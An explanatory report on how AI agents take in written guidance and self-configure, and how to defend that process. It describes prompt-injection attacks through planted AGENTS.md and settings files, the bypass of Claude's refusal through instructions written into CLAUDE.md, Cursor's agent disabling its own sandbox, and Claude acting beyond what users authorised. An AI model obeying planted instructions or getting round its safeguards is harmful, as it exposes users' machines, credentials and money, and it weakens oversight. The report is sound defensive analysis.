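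The experiment varied the length of the instruction file (25 to 500 lines), the position of the instruction, the number of instruction files, and whether a second file contained a contradictory instruction. It covered 1,650 sessions and 16,050 functions, with five tasks and two software projects. Most sessions used Claude Sonnet 4.6, and smaller sets used Opus 4.6 and 4.7.

Length, contradiction, position, and the number of files had no detectable effect. For length and contradiction, the data were at least ten times more likely if there was no effect than if there was one. For position and the number of files, the data did not provide positive evidence that there was no effect.

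The result for contradictions seems to conflict with Anthropic's warning that Claude may choose arbitrarily between contradictory rules, but McMillan's two instructions weren't evenly matched. One was a request for an exact comment, with a reason, while the other was general advice to keep functions free of comments. The experiment didn't test a more evenly matched pair, such as two guides that recommend $100 and $500.

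Each additional function in a session lowered the odds of compliance by about 5.6%. If the decline were steady, an agent that complied 90% of the time on its first function would comply about 79% of the time on its sixteenth, though much of the decline came within the first three or four functions. The decline was detectable in only two of the three tasks that involved many functions. McMillan noticed the pattern during the analysis and hadn't planned to test for it, so a separate study is needed to confirm it. The choice of task affected compliance more than any feature of the files did, with a gap of 26.2 percentage points between two of the tasks.

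If the decline also occurs in other kinds of work, that is a reason to turn guidance into settings. A guide might tell the invoice agent to compare the bank details on every invoice with the supplier's earlier ones. The model would have to follow that instruction again for each invoice, and could skip it on the sixteenth. A threshold in the payment software applies to every invoice, however long the session has lasted, but it does so even if the threshold is wrong.

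Adding McMillan's comment took no judgement, so his results don't show how well an agent handles a phrase like "large payments". Neither his results nor the reported ETH Zurich measures show whether published security rules, such as the Open Source Security Foundation's guide for code assistants or the Coalition for Secure AI's CodeGuard, make an agent safer. Fujinuma and colleagues came closer to testing this when they put a security policy in Sonnet 4.5's system prompt, which gave modest protection against planted instructions. Their test measured resistance to attack, but the quality of the settings an agent chooses is still unmeasured.

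### Rules in a fixed format

One way to reduce misreadings is to publish settings as structured data, so that the agent has less to interpret. Mavračić (2025), in *Policy Cards*, proposes a file that accompanies a deployed agent and sets out what it may do. Each rule has five parts:

(subject, action, resource, condition, effect)

The effect must be "allow", "deny" or "require_escalation". For the invoice firm, a rule might be:

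(invoice agent, pay, supplier invoice, amount > $500, require_escalation)

An agent that receives this rule doesn't have to choose a threshold or decide whether the sentence is an order or a description. The format also requires a named approver, a justification and a time limit for each exception, whereas prose guides often leave exceptions vague. The card itself can have an expiry date, which would help with stale guidance if the harness refused to use expired cards.

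A program called a validator checks each card and rejects, for example, unknown effects, missing sections and expiry dates before the start date. But in the excerpt of the format that Mavračić prints, the condition is an ordinary text string. A validator that only checked for text there would accept "amount is large", and the agent would have to interpret that phrase again.

Mavračić provides validated example cards for finance, healthcare and defence. Validation shows that a card is complete and consistent, not that its rules are wise. A card can pass with a threshold of either $500 or $10,000. Somebody still has to choose the threshold, and a publisher who doesn't know the firm is badly placed to choose it.

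Mavračić intends the card for both the agent and software that enforces rules, and it matters which of them reads it. The agent can't reinterpret the limit if the payment software reads the card, but if only the agent reads it, the rule is just more text in the model's context, though clearer than most.

Kholkar and Ahuja's Policy-as-Prompt keeps the documents in prose and gives the job of judging to a second model. It works in four stages:

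1. A model extracts rules from an organisation's documents and classifies them by whether they describe permitted or forbidden inputs or outputs. Another model checks each rule.
2. The system adds examples from the documents to the rules.
3. It turns the rules and examples into instructions for two checkers, one for what goes into the agent and one for what comes out. Security engineers approve these instructions, reject them or ask for changes.
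4. When the agent runs, a model follows the checkers' instructions to classify each input and output and gives a short reason. Software then allows it, blocks it or raises an alert.

The agent no longer decides whether its own work follows the rules, but the checker has to interpret them. If the firm's document mentions only "large payments", the checker has to decide what counts as large, and may decide differently each time. The examples help if they include amounts near the limit.

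Kholkar and Ahuja tested the checkers on 100 inputs and 100 outputs for each application. With GPT-4o, the checkers were right about 73% of inputs and 71% of outputs in the HR application, and 70% and 68% in the security one. With Gemma-1B, the smallest model, they were right less than half the time. Kholkar and Ahuja consider GPT-4o's accuracy good enough for a first line of defence that flags unclear cases for people. It would be too low for payments if the checkers were the only safeguard. Overall accuracy also doesn't show whether the errors came from letting harmful requests through or blocking legitimate ones.

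Engineers reportedly put the generated policies into use after minimal changes. That is surprising, since the best model had missed nearly half of the HR rules and about four fifths of the security ones. The engineers may have judged that the missing rules mattered little, or they may not have noticed the gaps, because a draft policy doesn't list its missing rules.

For a few settings, a small program can replace the written guidance. USC's *anywhere agents* is a shared configuration for Claude Code and Codex whose author has used a version of it daily since early 2026. It includes a guard that blocks destructive commands in Git, the system programmers use to track changes to their code. The guard's rules define which commands are destructive, so the agent doesn't have to interpret the word. This works when somebody can specify the dangerous actions in advance, as with a payment limit. It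 is less useful for advice such as "check that the supplier is genuine". The configuration also refreshes every session, so a deployer who uses it is trusting its author's later changes too.

### The file in the Downloads folder

An agent can also apply guidance that its owner never chose, and change settings far outside the folder where it found the text. Forever Security's *Markdown Is the New Executable* describes an AGENTS.md file, planted in a customer's Downloads folder, that had this effect when the firm tested it.

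The package it named, function-color, was part of a malicious campaign on npm, a public library of JavaScript code. Help Net Security reports that the campaign had gone unnoticed for about two years and that npm has since removed the package. Blocking a known malicious package is routine, but the researchers, Gal Weizman and Omer Samet, investigated further because the instruction to install it had come from a text file disguised as a 13 KB set of engineering guidelines.

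They opened Codex in a folder containing AGENTS.md and gave it an unrelated task. Before starting the task, Codex added a tool server, labelled as project tools, to its own configuration. It then installed the package. Clubic's *Codex et Claude Code peuvent être piégés par un fichier* explains that this configuration applies to the whole machine. Every later Codex session therefore starts the attacker's program, whichever folder the user is working in. Deleting AGENTS.md doesn't undo the change, because it is stored in Codex's configuration file.

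The success rate of over 90% for Codex comes mostly from tests that replaced the real package with a harmless one that opened a calculator. The researchers ran the real package only once, in an isolated virtual machine. Neither Help Net Security nor Clubic gives the number of attempts or the model versions, so it is hard to tell how precise the rate is or whether it still holds.

The researchers' own file for Claude Code worked about half the time. It redirected the agent's traffic to their server. Each message carried the login token that keeps the user signed in, and the researchers used a captured token to take over the account. The next time Claude Code started in that folder, their server could reply in place of the model with commands to run outside the sandbox. In about a fifth of tests, they got code to run during the first session by having Claude Code start a helper agent, which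 used the new setting immediately.

A real attacker wrote the Codex file, and its purpose was different, so the two rates don't show that Codex is nearly twice as vulnerable as Claude Code.

The file can arrive without anyone clicking anything or making a mistake, which Forever Security claims is true of the whole attack. But somebody still has to start an agent in Downloads, and Codex also has to trust that folder. About half of the firm's customers start agents there at least sometimes, and Clubic reports more than 1,300 starts of Claude Code from that folder. About a quarter of agent sessions also open a browser, so an agent could visit the website that saves the file. These figures describe the firm's own customers, who may not be typical.

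Weizman and Samet argue that OpenAI and Anthropic have nothing to patch, because an agent that follows the instruction file in its folder is working as designed. That is a fair description of the first step, but the vendors could keep instruction files and still prevent a file in one folder from changing settings for every other folder.

Clubic reports that both companies advise users to start agents in their current project's folder, never in Downloads, and to keep approvals and the sandbox switched on. It quotes neither company, so this may be general advice rather than a reply to the report. Help Net Security's *Researchers broke the browsers built into VS Code, Cursor, Copilot, Codex* (2026) describes related flaws that Forever found in the browsers inside coding tools. Anthropic and Microsoft took a clearer position on those reports, declining them and pointing to the prompt that asks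 users whether they trust a project folder. Weizman replied that a tool is unusable in a folder the user doesn't trust, so everyone clicks "Trust". If he is right, the condition that Codex must trust Downloads also gives little protection.

Agents have sometimes switched off their own safeguards without being told to. For example, Cursor's agent disabled its sandbox after the sandbox blocked a command.

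### Why one bad reading can last

A misreading that stays in the model's context disappears when the session ends, but one that the agent writes into its own settings can persist. The model's later judgement may then not matter, because the harness applies the settings file whether or not the model agrees with it. With an instruction file, the model still decides each time whether to follow it, and may refuse.

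ETN's *Tekoälyagentti voidaan kaapata projektitiedostolla*, a Finnish article on a 2026 report by the security company Check Point, describes flaws in how Claude Code handled a project's settings files. One file could run an attacker's command as soon as the agent opened the project. Another could start a malicious tool server without warning the user. A third flaw let an attacker redirect the session through their own server and capture login details. Developers have since fixed these flaws, but Check Point considers the problem wider because many coding agents automatically trust settings that come with a project.

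Attackers have also used such files outside the laboratory. Google Cloud describes a malicious settings file for a code editor, disguised as part of a coding challenge, that led to harmful code being downloaded when a user opened the folder. Security scanners missed it for several days after somebody first submitted it to VirusTotal, a service that checks files for malware.

Instruction files can also carry one decision into many sessions. ETN describes an attacker who broke into the systems of nine Mexican government agencies with the help of Claude Code. Claude refused at first, so the attacker put instructions for penetration testing (authorised attempts to break into a system) into CLAUDE.md, and Claude adopted them in later sessions. Over 34 sessions, the attacker's 1,088 prompts led to 5,317 commands by the AI. The guidance didn't come from outside, since the attacker was the agent's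 own user, but the case shows that a person doesn't have to persuade the model again in every session.

A simple calculation, with made-up numbers, shows how much lasting changes can matter. Suppose the invoice agent rereads its guide every morning and has a 1% chance of misreading the threshold. If the setting lasts only for the day, the firm can expect one bad day in 100. If the agent saves the setting and later readings never correct it, the chance that a bad threshold is in force on day n is:

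1 − 0.99ⁿ

This is 63% on day 100, and the firm can expect about 37 bad days in the first 100.

The assumption that later readings never correct the mistake is pessimistic. An agent that rewrote the setting from the guide every morning would usually correct a misreading the next day, but it would also overwrite any threshold the owner had chosen. An agent that avoids this by keeping existing values will also keep its own mistakes, unless the settings file records where each value came from. An agent that reads the guide only once, at setup, avoids the daily risk of misreading it. It has a 1% chance of 100 bad days, so the average is again one bad day, but the bad days all fall on the firms whose agents misread the guide at setup.

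A bad setting can also remove a check on later mistakes. If the agent reads "reduce unnecessary interruptions" as permission to stop asking before it edits its own settings, it can make later changes without the owner's knowledge. If it also turns off the payment log to save disk space, the owner loses the record of which payments went out under the wrong limit. A deployer can prevent this by keeping the approval and logging settings where the agent can't write to them.

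People sometimes publish settings files by accident along with their software. Check Point found local Claude Code settings files in 428 of the roughly 46,500 published software packages it examined. About one in 13 of those files contained working login details for services such as npm or GitHub. If an agent follows a guide to connect to an outside service and saves a password or key in its settings, that password or key may later be published with the project.

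## Review by people and by other models before guidance takes effect

The owner of the invoice firm has three chances to catch a bad setting, and each check reveals different faults. She can read the guide before the agent loads it, compare the old settings with the proposed ones before the agent saves them, and test or watch the agent afterwards.

| Fault | Reading the guide | Comparing old and new settings | Testing or watching the agent |
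|---|---|---|---|
| A planted instruction to send out the bank login | Yes, if the reader recognises it | No, because no setting changes | Yes, but perhaps after the login has gone |
| An attacker raised the guide's threshold from $100 to $10,000 | Unlikely, since the number looks ordinary | Yes | Only with an invoice between the two amounts |
| The agent took "large payments" to mean those above $10,000 | No, because the guide is sound | Yes | Only with an invoice below $10,000 that she considers large |
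| The payment software no longer obeys the setting | No | No, because the new value looks right | Yes, with an invoice above the threshold |

Testing a setting can take little effort. If the agent is supposed to ask its owner before paying more than $100, she can send it a harmless invoice for $150 and see whether it asks. ClawHub's scanner doesn't run the skills it reviews, so it would miss a setting that has no effect. But a test covers only the situations the tester thought of, and an attack can be designed to start only in a different situation. The library in NVIDIA's experiment, for example, behaved normally until it detected Codex.

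### Reading the guide

Kao and colleagues gave 15 people three README files each, with planted instructions to send out private data. None of the 15 identified a planted instruction as suspicious. In 24 of the 45 questionnaires, participants reported nothing abnormal, and in 18 they mentioned only grammar or awkward phrasing. In the other 3, they expressed vague unease but didn't point to the instruction.

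The participants were asked to find sentences that needed clarifying, revising or removing, and the researchers deliberately didn't mention security. All the participants were aged 23 to 30 and came from one European university. The result therefore measures casual reading by a small group. Even for that group, a score of 0 out of 15 is statistically compatible with a true detection rate of up to about 18%. People who know they are looking for an attack would probably do better, but Kao and colleagues leave that test to future work. Still, a user who pastes a forty-page guide into a chat window is likely to read it casually, if at all.

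The team also tested six language models and 12 rule-based scanners from the security toolkit LLM Guard. Eight of the scanners detected none of the planted instructions. The table gives the share of files each of the other detectors flagged as unsafe.

| Detector | Sound files | Instruction in the file | Instruction behind a link |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anonymize (personal data) | 90% | 100% | 90% |
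| BanCode (program code) | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| BanSubstrings (listed words) | 70% | 100% | 100% |
| PromptInjection | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| GPT-4o | 0% | 90% | 30% |
| o3 | 0% | 90% | 10% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0% | 80% | 10% |
| o3-mini | 0% | 30% | 0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0% | 30% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 10% | 0% | 0% |

The scanners with high detection rates also flagged most harmless files. The word list in BanSubstrings included "test" and "hello", which appear in many ordinary installation guides.

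When the instruction was in the file itself, GPT-4o and o3 caught 90% of cases and flagged no sound file. Kao and colleagues are therefore too harsh on the best models in these cases when they conclude that neither rules nor models detect the attack reliably without too many false alarms. The models were given only a short prompt asking whether the file was safe and why, so a better prompt might have raised the detection rates. But all the rates are multiples of 10%, so the samples may have been small.

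The models did much worse when the instruction was on a linked page. The prompt concerned only the README file, so they probably never saw that page.

### Scanners on skill marketplaces

Marketplaces now scan skills automatically, and their scanners flag many of them. In *Demystifying Detectors Guarding Agent Skill Hubs*, Yang, Ying and colleagues (2026) collected reports on about 84,000 ClawHub skills from SkillSpector, an NVIDIA scanner. SkillSpector recommended against installing 45.8% of the skills.

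Most such alarms are probably false. Holzbauer and colleagues reviewed 2,887 cases in which a scanner had flagged a skill, checking whether the skill fitted the GitHub project around it and considering the project's age, activity and popularity. Only 15 cases (0.52%) still looked suspicious. They regard the result as a way to sort alarms rather than as proof that a skill is safe. An attacker can still build a project that matches a malicious skill or take over an established one.

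Yang and colleagues tested six detectors on seven collections of skills labelled malicious or benign. Skill-vetter, a skill that guides a coding agent through a security review, was the most accurate overall. With the model Qwen3.6, it missed 7.0% of malicious skills and flagged 6.3% of benign ones. With the same model, Cisco's skill-scanner, the best detector in use on a marketplace, missed 4.9% of malicious skills and flagged 17.8% of benign ones.

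Results for Cisco's scanner vary widely between studies. *The Devil Wears Markdown* (2026) tested it on 80 malicious and 60 benign skills, and *MaliciousSkillBench* (2026) ran a local configuration of it on a larger collection.

| Study | Configuration | Malicious skills caught | Benign skills flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues | With Qwen3.6 | 95.1% | 17.8% |
| *The Devil Wears Markdown* | Number of alerts | 91% | 55% |
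| *The Devil Wears Markdown* | With a small model, Qwen3:8B | 85% | 67% |
| *MaliciousSkillBench* | Local | 6.5% | 0.4% |

The table shows that a deployer can't rely on a single published detection rate. The studies can't be compared directly to find the best configuration, because they used different skills and different rules for what counted as an alarm. Adding a model didn't always help, since the small one caught fewer malicious skills and raised more false alarms.

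False alarms also use up a reviewer's attention. Suppose 10 out of 1,000 published guides are malicious, and a scanner performs as Cisco's did in the test by Yang and colleagues. It would flag 9 or 10 of the malicious guides and about 176 of the other 990, so only about one alarm in 20 would be real. A reviewer who checks them will soon expect the next one to be false. With skill-vetter's rates, about one alarm in eight would be real.

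Detectors also tend to do better on harmful code than on harmful prose, and prose matters more for written guidance. *MalSkillBench* (Guo, Jia and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 detection tools on 3,944 malicious and 4,000 benign skills. The strongest tool designed for skills caught 98.4% of attacks that used code, but its detection rate fell sharply for attacks written as instructions to the agent. Tests on real malicious skills can hide this weakness. Of the 703 that Guo and colleagues collected, 86.3% tried to get the agent to install fake required software, and very few relied on instructions alone.

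A marketplace can combine several scanners to cover more types of attack. *ClawHub Security Signals* (Koc, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) compared three scanners on 67,453 ClawHub skills. Of the skills flagged by at least one scanner, 81.9% were flagged by only one, and only 0.69% of the whole collection was flagged by all three. Koc and colleagues attribute this to the scanners inspecting different things. VirusTotal looks mainly for known malware, while SkillSpector examines what a skill instructs an agent to do. This is a good reason to use both, but it doesn't show which alarms were right. ClawHub's final verdicts came from a language model that had seen the scanners' results, not from people.

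Safety guidance is likely to set off many false alarms. Yang and colleagues found that false alarms often came from sensitive operations, such as access to passwords, that served a skill's legitimate purpose. In some misses, a model identified a threat but then classed it as harmless or outside its task. Revised prompts improved skill-vetter's accuracy in eight of nine settings, so some of these errors can be fixed.

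Yang and colleagues also excluded skills with a legitimate purpose but potentially harmful behaviour from their tests, because the detectors have no separate category for them. The tests therefore leave out honest mistakes, such as a well-meant guide that recommends a $10,000 threshold to a small firm.

### Approving an agent's actions

Instead of reviewing the guide, the owner could have the agent ask for permission before each command or edit. Claude Code users approve 93% of such requests according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, and 97% according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most requests are for routine commands, so these rates don't prove carelessness.

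An experiment in the second article gives stronger evidence. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers for what they knew only as a coding study. Partway through each session, one permission request showed a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) blocked it. About 17% blocked it when it appeared early in a session, and about 5% did after 50 or more requests, which is consistent with approval fatigue.

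The testers worked in a test environment and not on their own projects, so they had less to lose than the owner of an invoice firm. Anthropic also published the results to justify a new default, auto mode, in which a model reviews actions instead of the user. Both are reasons to doubt that 13.6% applies to other users, but low stakes alone don't explain why the rate fell as the sessions went on.

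People also approve harmful actions because the request doesn't tell them enough. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of those cases, users let the agent act without asking, and in 31 the request was uninformative (some had both problems). For instance, a request to run a setup script shows the script's name but not the files it will change.

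A harness that treats repeated approval as a sign of trust could be wrong. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, suggests that repeated approval may instead reflect habit, fatigue or pressure to keep working. However, people who turn on automatic approval may still be supervising the agent. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) cites usage data showing that experienced Claude Code users did so more often, but also interrupted the agent more often.

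The AI Now Institute, which studies the social effects of AI, argues that human oversight is not enough. Its researchers Boyan Milanov and Heidy Khlaaf tested agents built on Anthropic's and OpenAI's models and meant to check untrusted code for security problems. Instructions planted in the code got the agents to run an attacker's commands on the user's machine. The institute argues that adding approval requests wouldn't solve this, because developers under time pressure can't intervene meaningfully when they tire of the requests and tend to trust an automated system's judgement. It advises against using agents on untrusted material if they can run code or reach sensitive systems.

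The exploit is a proof of concept and didn't measure how well people review an agent's actions. Anthropic's experiment supports the institute's argument in cases where people face a long series of requests. The argument is weaker for a single decision about a few settings, which the owner can make before the agent starts work.

### Comparing old and new settings

For the invoice firm, a comparison of settings could be this short:

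| Setting | Now | Proposed | Reason in the guide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval threshold | $500 | $10,000 | "Require approval for large payments" |
| Payment log | On | Off | "Save disk space" |
| Daily payment limit | None | $3,000 | "Cap each day's spending" |

The owner can see that the first two changes make her less safe without reading forty pages or working out whether an attacker, an outdated guide or the agent's own misreading caused them.

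Some indirect evidence suggests that people take more care with this kind of decision. According to Anthropic, Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans the agent presents for approval, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. A plan covers several steps at once and comes up less often. But users may reject a plan because they want a different feature, so the 39% doesn't measure how well they notice danger. None of the studies above tested whether people spot a harmful value in a table of settings.

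Some agent tools already offer parts of such a review. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) describes how Gemini CLI and Codex ask the user before expanding the agent's permissions. LangChain, a toolkit for building agents, also lets the user edit an action before approving it. The owner could then replace $10,000 with $1,000 instead of accepting or rejecting the whole change.

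The harness should produce the table from the settings files, because an agent's own report can leave out a change.

Even with an accurate table, the owner may not know whether a $3,000 daily limit is sensible, since she turned to a guide because she didn't know what the threshold should be. But she can ask her accountant about one number more easily than about a whole guide. The comparison also works less well for instructions in prose. In *CONTRA*, two edits that looked harmless separately led an agent to delete messages in bulk when combined.

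Frequent reviews would bring back approval fatigue. If the agent fetches a guide every 30 minutes and shows the owner a table each time, she faces up to 48 decisions a day. The harness can avoid most of these by asking her only when a setting would change.

### A model that reviews the change

Auto mode gives the approval decision to a classifier, a model that allows or blocks each action. In Anthropic's experiment, the classifier blocked 89.0% of the dangerous commands. Human testers blocked 13.6% of the whole set but only 5% (6 of 116) of the commands the classifier allowed, so requiring approval from both would have raised the share blocked to only 89.6%. Some commands were probably hard for both, so adding a second reviewer may help less than one would expect from its overall detection rate.

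One of the classifier's default rules blocks changes to the agent's own permission settings, which is the kind of change self-configuration makes. Anthropic removes tool results and the agent's explanations from the classifier's input. If the invoice agent downloaded a malicious guide, the classifier would receive the owner's request and the agent's attempt to raise the threshold, but not the guide. The attacker's text therefore couldn't influence the classifier directly, but the classifier also couldn't check whether the new threshold matched the guide.

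But the classifier could easily mistake an owner's request to "apply this guide" for consent to every change the guide recommends. In an earlier test on 52 real cases in which Claude had gone beyond what a user authorised, the classifier missed 17%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, it detected the danger but misclassified the action as one the user had consented to. Anthropic doesn't report testing a request to apply a guide, and it still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to important systems themselves.

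### AgentRisk's validation by agents

AgentRisk promises that its own agents will check each submission, with "no human bottleneck". They can check only the source text, because they don't know which settings another firm's agent will choose or what it will do with them. That agent can therefore still set a bad threshold from a sound record.

A reviewing model also has to read text that an attacker may have written, and there is good evidence that this is dangerous. In the AI Now Institute's test, planted instructions took effect while the agents were looking for security problems. In NVIDIA's test, a planted comment misled the model that summarised the change. Anthropic's solution is to hide the outside text from the reviewer, but AgentRisk can't do this because its agents have to read the submission to judge it.

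GitLab's *Security threats in agentic systems* describes another precaution, dividing the work between two agents. One reads the outside text but can't change anything, and the other can post a comment but sees only the first agent's paraphrase. AgentRisk could use the same division so that the agent that accepts submissions never reads them directly. This would make it harder for a planted instruction to reach that agent, but the paraphrase could still include a false threshold.

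A reviewer may also share weaknesses with the model that wrote the submission or the one that will follow it. The evidence is mixed. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which ran the main agent in the README experiments, flagged only 30% of the planted instructions when Kao and colleagues used it as a detector. GPT-4o flagged 90%, although it had often followed such instructions as an agent in the team's simulation. In Fujinuma and colleagues' experiments, a second instance of Sonnet 4.5 cleaned the skills before the first used them, which prevented most of the attacks that had otherwise succeeded. A model can therefore catch malicious instructions that it might follow during a task. None of these experiments compared reviewers from the same and different model families on the same guidance, so they don't show how much a shared model weakens a review.

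Incentives are the part of review with the least evidence. AgentRisk pays contributors when it accepts their work, which gives them a reason to write whatever its agents will accept. The project also needs new records to grow, but there is no sign that its reviewing agents earn anything by accepting them. Circle's *Altruist and Adversary* (2026) describes the closest real case, a contest on Moltbook in which OpenClaw agents competed for shares of $30,000 in USDC by submitting projects and voting on them. Of 1,851 votes, 499 went to submissions that broke the contest's rules. Some agents voted for themselves, and others offered to trade votes. Unlike AgentRisk's reviewers, these voters were also contestants, and Circle suspects that people controlled some of the accounts.

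AgentRisk also promises to check accuracy, which is hard to do from a submission alone. The record of the $250,000 payment is well structured and plausible, and its countermeasures are mostly sensible. But the cause and date it gives may be wrong, and a reviewer could discover this only by looking for outside evidence, such as the owner's account or the transaction record. AgentRisk doesn't say whether its agents look for such evidence, or whether they reviewed the $250,000 record at all.

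## Checking where guidance came from and how old it is

Reviewing a guide protects the invoice firm only if the agent later loads the same text that the owner reviewed. Suppose she accepts version 8 of the guide, which recommends approval above $100. An attacker could then replace the page with one that recommends $10,000, or with an old version that the publisher has withdrawn. Software can detect either change without understanding the guide, but it can't show that $100 was good advice.

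### Hashes and pins

A hash, or digest, is a short fingerprint computed from a file. SHA-256, a common method, turns a file of any length into a 256-bit number, written as 64 characters. Changing one character in the file produces a completely different hash. There are 2²⁵⁶ (about 10⁷⁷) possible hashes, and nobody has yet found two different files with the same one. The Website Specification, a site with advice on building websites, publishes that advice as a skill and lists the skill's hash, which begins b441f83e. Anyone can download the skill, compute its hash and compare it with the listed one.

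A matching hash shows that the file is the expected one, but not who wrote it or whether a newer version exists. The check is also only as reliable as the source of the expected hash. If the same web page supplies the guide and its hash, an attacker who controls the page can replace both.

Pinning means accepting only one exact version of a file, usually by storing its hash. If the owner pins version 8 in the harness, the harness rejects the $10,000 page because its hash doesn't match. But the harness also rejects version 9, even if that version corrects a mistake. Li, Wu and colleagues cite a scan of 42,447 skills, published in January 2026, that found at least one security vulnerability in 26.1% of them. Pinning a vulnerable skill would keep the vulnerability in place until somebody reviewed a new version and pinned that instead.

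### Signatures

A digital signature lets the owner accept new versions without getting a trustworthy hash for each one. The publisher creates two linked keys, keeps the private one secret and gives out the public one. To release a version, the publisher computes

signature = Sign(private key, hash of the text)

and the firm's harness checks it with

Verify(public key, hash of the text, signature) = valid or invalid

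The firm needs to get the public key from a reliable source only once. After that, an attacker who takes over the publisher's website can't produce a valid signature for a changed guide without the private key.

A valid signature proves that somebody with the private key signed this exact text. That person is usually the publisher, but could be a thief. The signature is still valid if the publisher typed $10,000 by mistake. CrowdStrike's faulty 2024 update came from CrowdStrike, so checking its origin wouldn't have prevented the crash. A signature on its own also doesn't show that a text is current, because the signature on version 7 remains valid after version 8 comes out.

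A signature on the guide gives more protection than the encrypted connection that browsers mark with a padlock, which shows only that the text came from whoever controls the web address now. Someone who bought the SAFEGUARD.md domain could set up such a connection within minutes, but couldn't sign as the previous owner unless the sale included the private key.

### Transparency logs

An attacker who steals the publisher's private key could send a signed $10,000 guide to the invoice firm alone, and the publisher might never find out. A transparency log makes this harder to hide. It is a public list of releases that the log's operator can add to, but nobody can remove an entry unnoticed. The harness accepts a guide only with proof that it is on the list. Chrome and Safari already require something similar for the certificates that identify websites.

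The log hashes its entries in pairs, then hashes the results in pairs, and continues until one hash is left, which the operator signs. This keeps the proof short. With a million entries, a harness needs only about 20 hashes to check that a particular guide is among them (2²⁰ is slightly more than a million). If somebody altered an old entry, the final hash would change, and anyone who had kept the earlier final hash could detect this.

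The log leaves a public record of the false guide, which the publisher can find by watching for releases it didn't make. The log doesn't stop the firm from receiving the guide, and it offers little protection if nobody is watching.

### The Update Framework

An attacker can do harm using only authentic old files. In a rollback attack, the attacker sends an old version to a client, the program that checks for updates. In a freeze attack, the attacker keeps sending the client the files it already has, so the client never detects a new version. The Update Framework's *Security* lists both among the attacks that a secure update system has to handle. The Update Framework (TUF), an open design for such systems, combines signatures with version numbers and expiry dates, and divides the signing among several keys so that stealing one key does limited damage.

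The Update Framework's *Roles and metadata* sets out four required roles, each signing its own small file. The table applies them to the invoice guide, with invented dates and version numbers. In August the publisher released version 7, which recommended approval for invoices above $500. Criminals then started sending false invoices for $450, so at 07:00 on Monday 5 October 2026 the publisher released version 8, which lowered the threshold to $100.

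| File | Who signs it | Version | Expires | What it lists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Root | Any two of the publisher's three directors | 1 | 5 October 2027 | The trusted keys for each role |
| Targets | The guide's editor | 8 | 5 January 2027 | The hash and size of the guide |
| Snapshot | The release manager, every Monday | 31 | 19 October 2026 | The current version of the targets file |
| Timestamp | A server, every day at 08:00 | 212 | 7 October 2026, 08:00 | The hash and size of the snapshot file |

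The firm's harness received the root file when the owner set up the agent. It looks for updates every day at 09:00. On Monday, it does the following:

1. It downloads the timestamp file and checks the signature, the expiry date and the version number, which must not be lower than the last one it accepted (211).
2. The timestamp file lists a new hash for the snapshot file, so the harness downloads that file, compares the hash and makes the same three checks.
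3. The snapshot file lists version 8 of the targets file. The harness has version 7, so it downloads the new one and checks it too.
4. It downloads the guide and compares its size and hash with those in the targets file. Only then does it give the text to the agent.

On days without a new snapshot, the harness can stop after the first step. The harness runs every step without the model, so text in a malicious guide can't cause the model to skip a check.

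#### Replaying version 7

On Tuesday, an attacker takes over the publisher's website and restores version 7 with its original files and valid signatures. A harness that checked only signatures would accept them, and the agent would raise its threshold from $100 to $500. A harness using TUF has already accepted timestamp 212, so it rejects any timestamp with a lower number.

A second firm that sets up its agent on Tuesday at 09:00 has no earlier number to compare, but the expiry date protects it. The server signed number 211, the last timestamp to lead to version 7, on Sunday at 08:00. That timestamp expired 48 hours later, an hour before the second firm's check.

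#### Withholding version 8

Suppose the attacker starts a day earlier and controls the first firm's connection to the publisher. On Monday at 09:00, the harness receives Sunday's timestamp again. The timestamp has a valid signature, hasn't expired, and has the same number as before, so the harness detects no update. A false invoice for $450 would go through that day. On Tuesday at 09:00, the attacker still has nothing newer to send, and the harness detects that the timestamp has expired.

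TUF lets the harness detect that it may be missing an update, but it can't stop the attacker from blocking version 8. The owner has to decide beforehand what the harness should do in that case. For instance, it could hold every payment for approval until it gets a current timestamp.

If the publisher's server signs a new timestamp every R hours and each lasts L hours, an attacker can withhold an update unnoticed for at most L hours before the old timestamp expires. If the server breaks down just before it is due to sign, the last timestamp expires L − R hours later (24 hours in the example), and every firm's harness raises an alarm. A shorter lifetime therefore reveals attacks sooner but turns more ordinary breakdowns into alarms. Sigstore's *Why does it need to be so TUF?* calls TUF's defence against freezing and rollback its most controversial part, because it addresses a fairly narrow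 threat. The threat is less narrow for a guide whose new versions lower payment limits in response to fraud.

#### Stolen keys and mixed files

The timestamp key is the easiest to steal, since it has to be on a server that signs automatically. A thief who had it could sign fresh timestamps for the previous snapshot, number 30, and keep version 8 from firms that hadn't seen it yet. This would work until snapshot 30 expired on 12 October. The thief couldn't change the guide without also having the keys that the editor and release manager can keep offline.

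A thief with enough keys could also publish a snapshot numbered 999,999, which would make every later genuine snapshot look old. TUF's documentation calls this a fast-forward attack. To recover, the directors would issue a new root file that replaces the stolen keys, and the harness would then discard the inflated number.

The snapshot file matters most when guidance comes as several files. Suppose version 7 set the daily payment limit in the main guide, and version 8 moved it to a companion checklist. An attacker who combined the new guide with the old checklist would leave the agent with no daily limit, even though both files were authentic. The snapshot prevents this by listing which versions belong together.

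All these checks would pass even if the publisher's editor had mistakenly entered $10,000 in version 8. A waiting period would give others a chance to notice the mistake before the firm applied it. The publisher can also have the editor reread the guide before re-signing the targets file every three months, so that the expiry date reflects a recent review as well as a working server. The harness can't verify that the editor reread the guide.

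### What skill publishers offer in late 2026

Some websites already publish hashes for their skills. The Website Specification's *Agent Skills discovery* describes a draft standard, led by the Internet company Cloudflare and now at version 0.2.0. Under the standard, a site lists its skills in an index file at a fixed address, and each entry has a name, type, description, link and SHA-256 hash. Evil Martians' *Ship agent skills like packages* shows an index in this format on the company's own site, and the publishing tool Nuxt SEO adds the hashes to each entry. A hash is useful only if an agent's software checks it. AgentSkills CLI, a tool for installing skills, makes that check mandatory for indexes in the current format.

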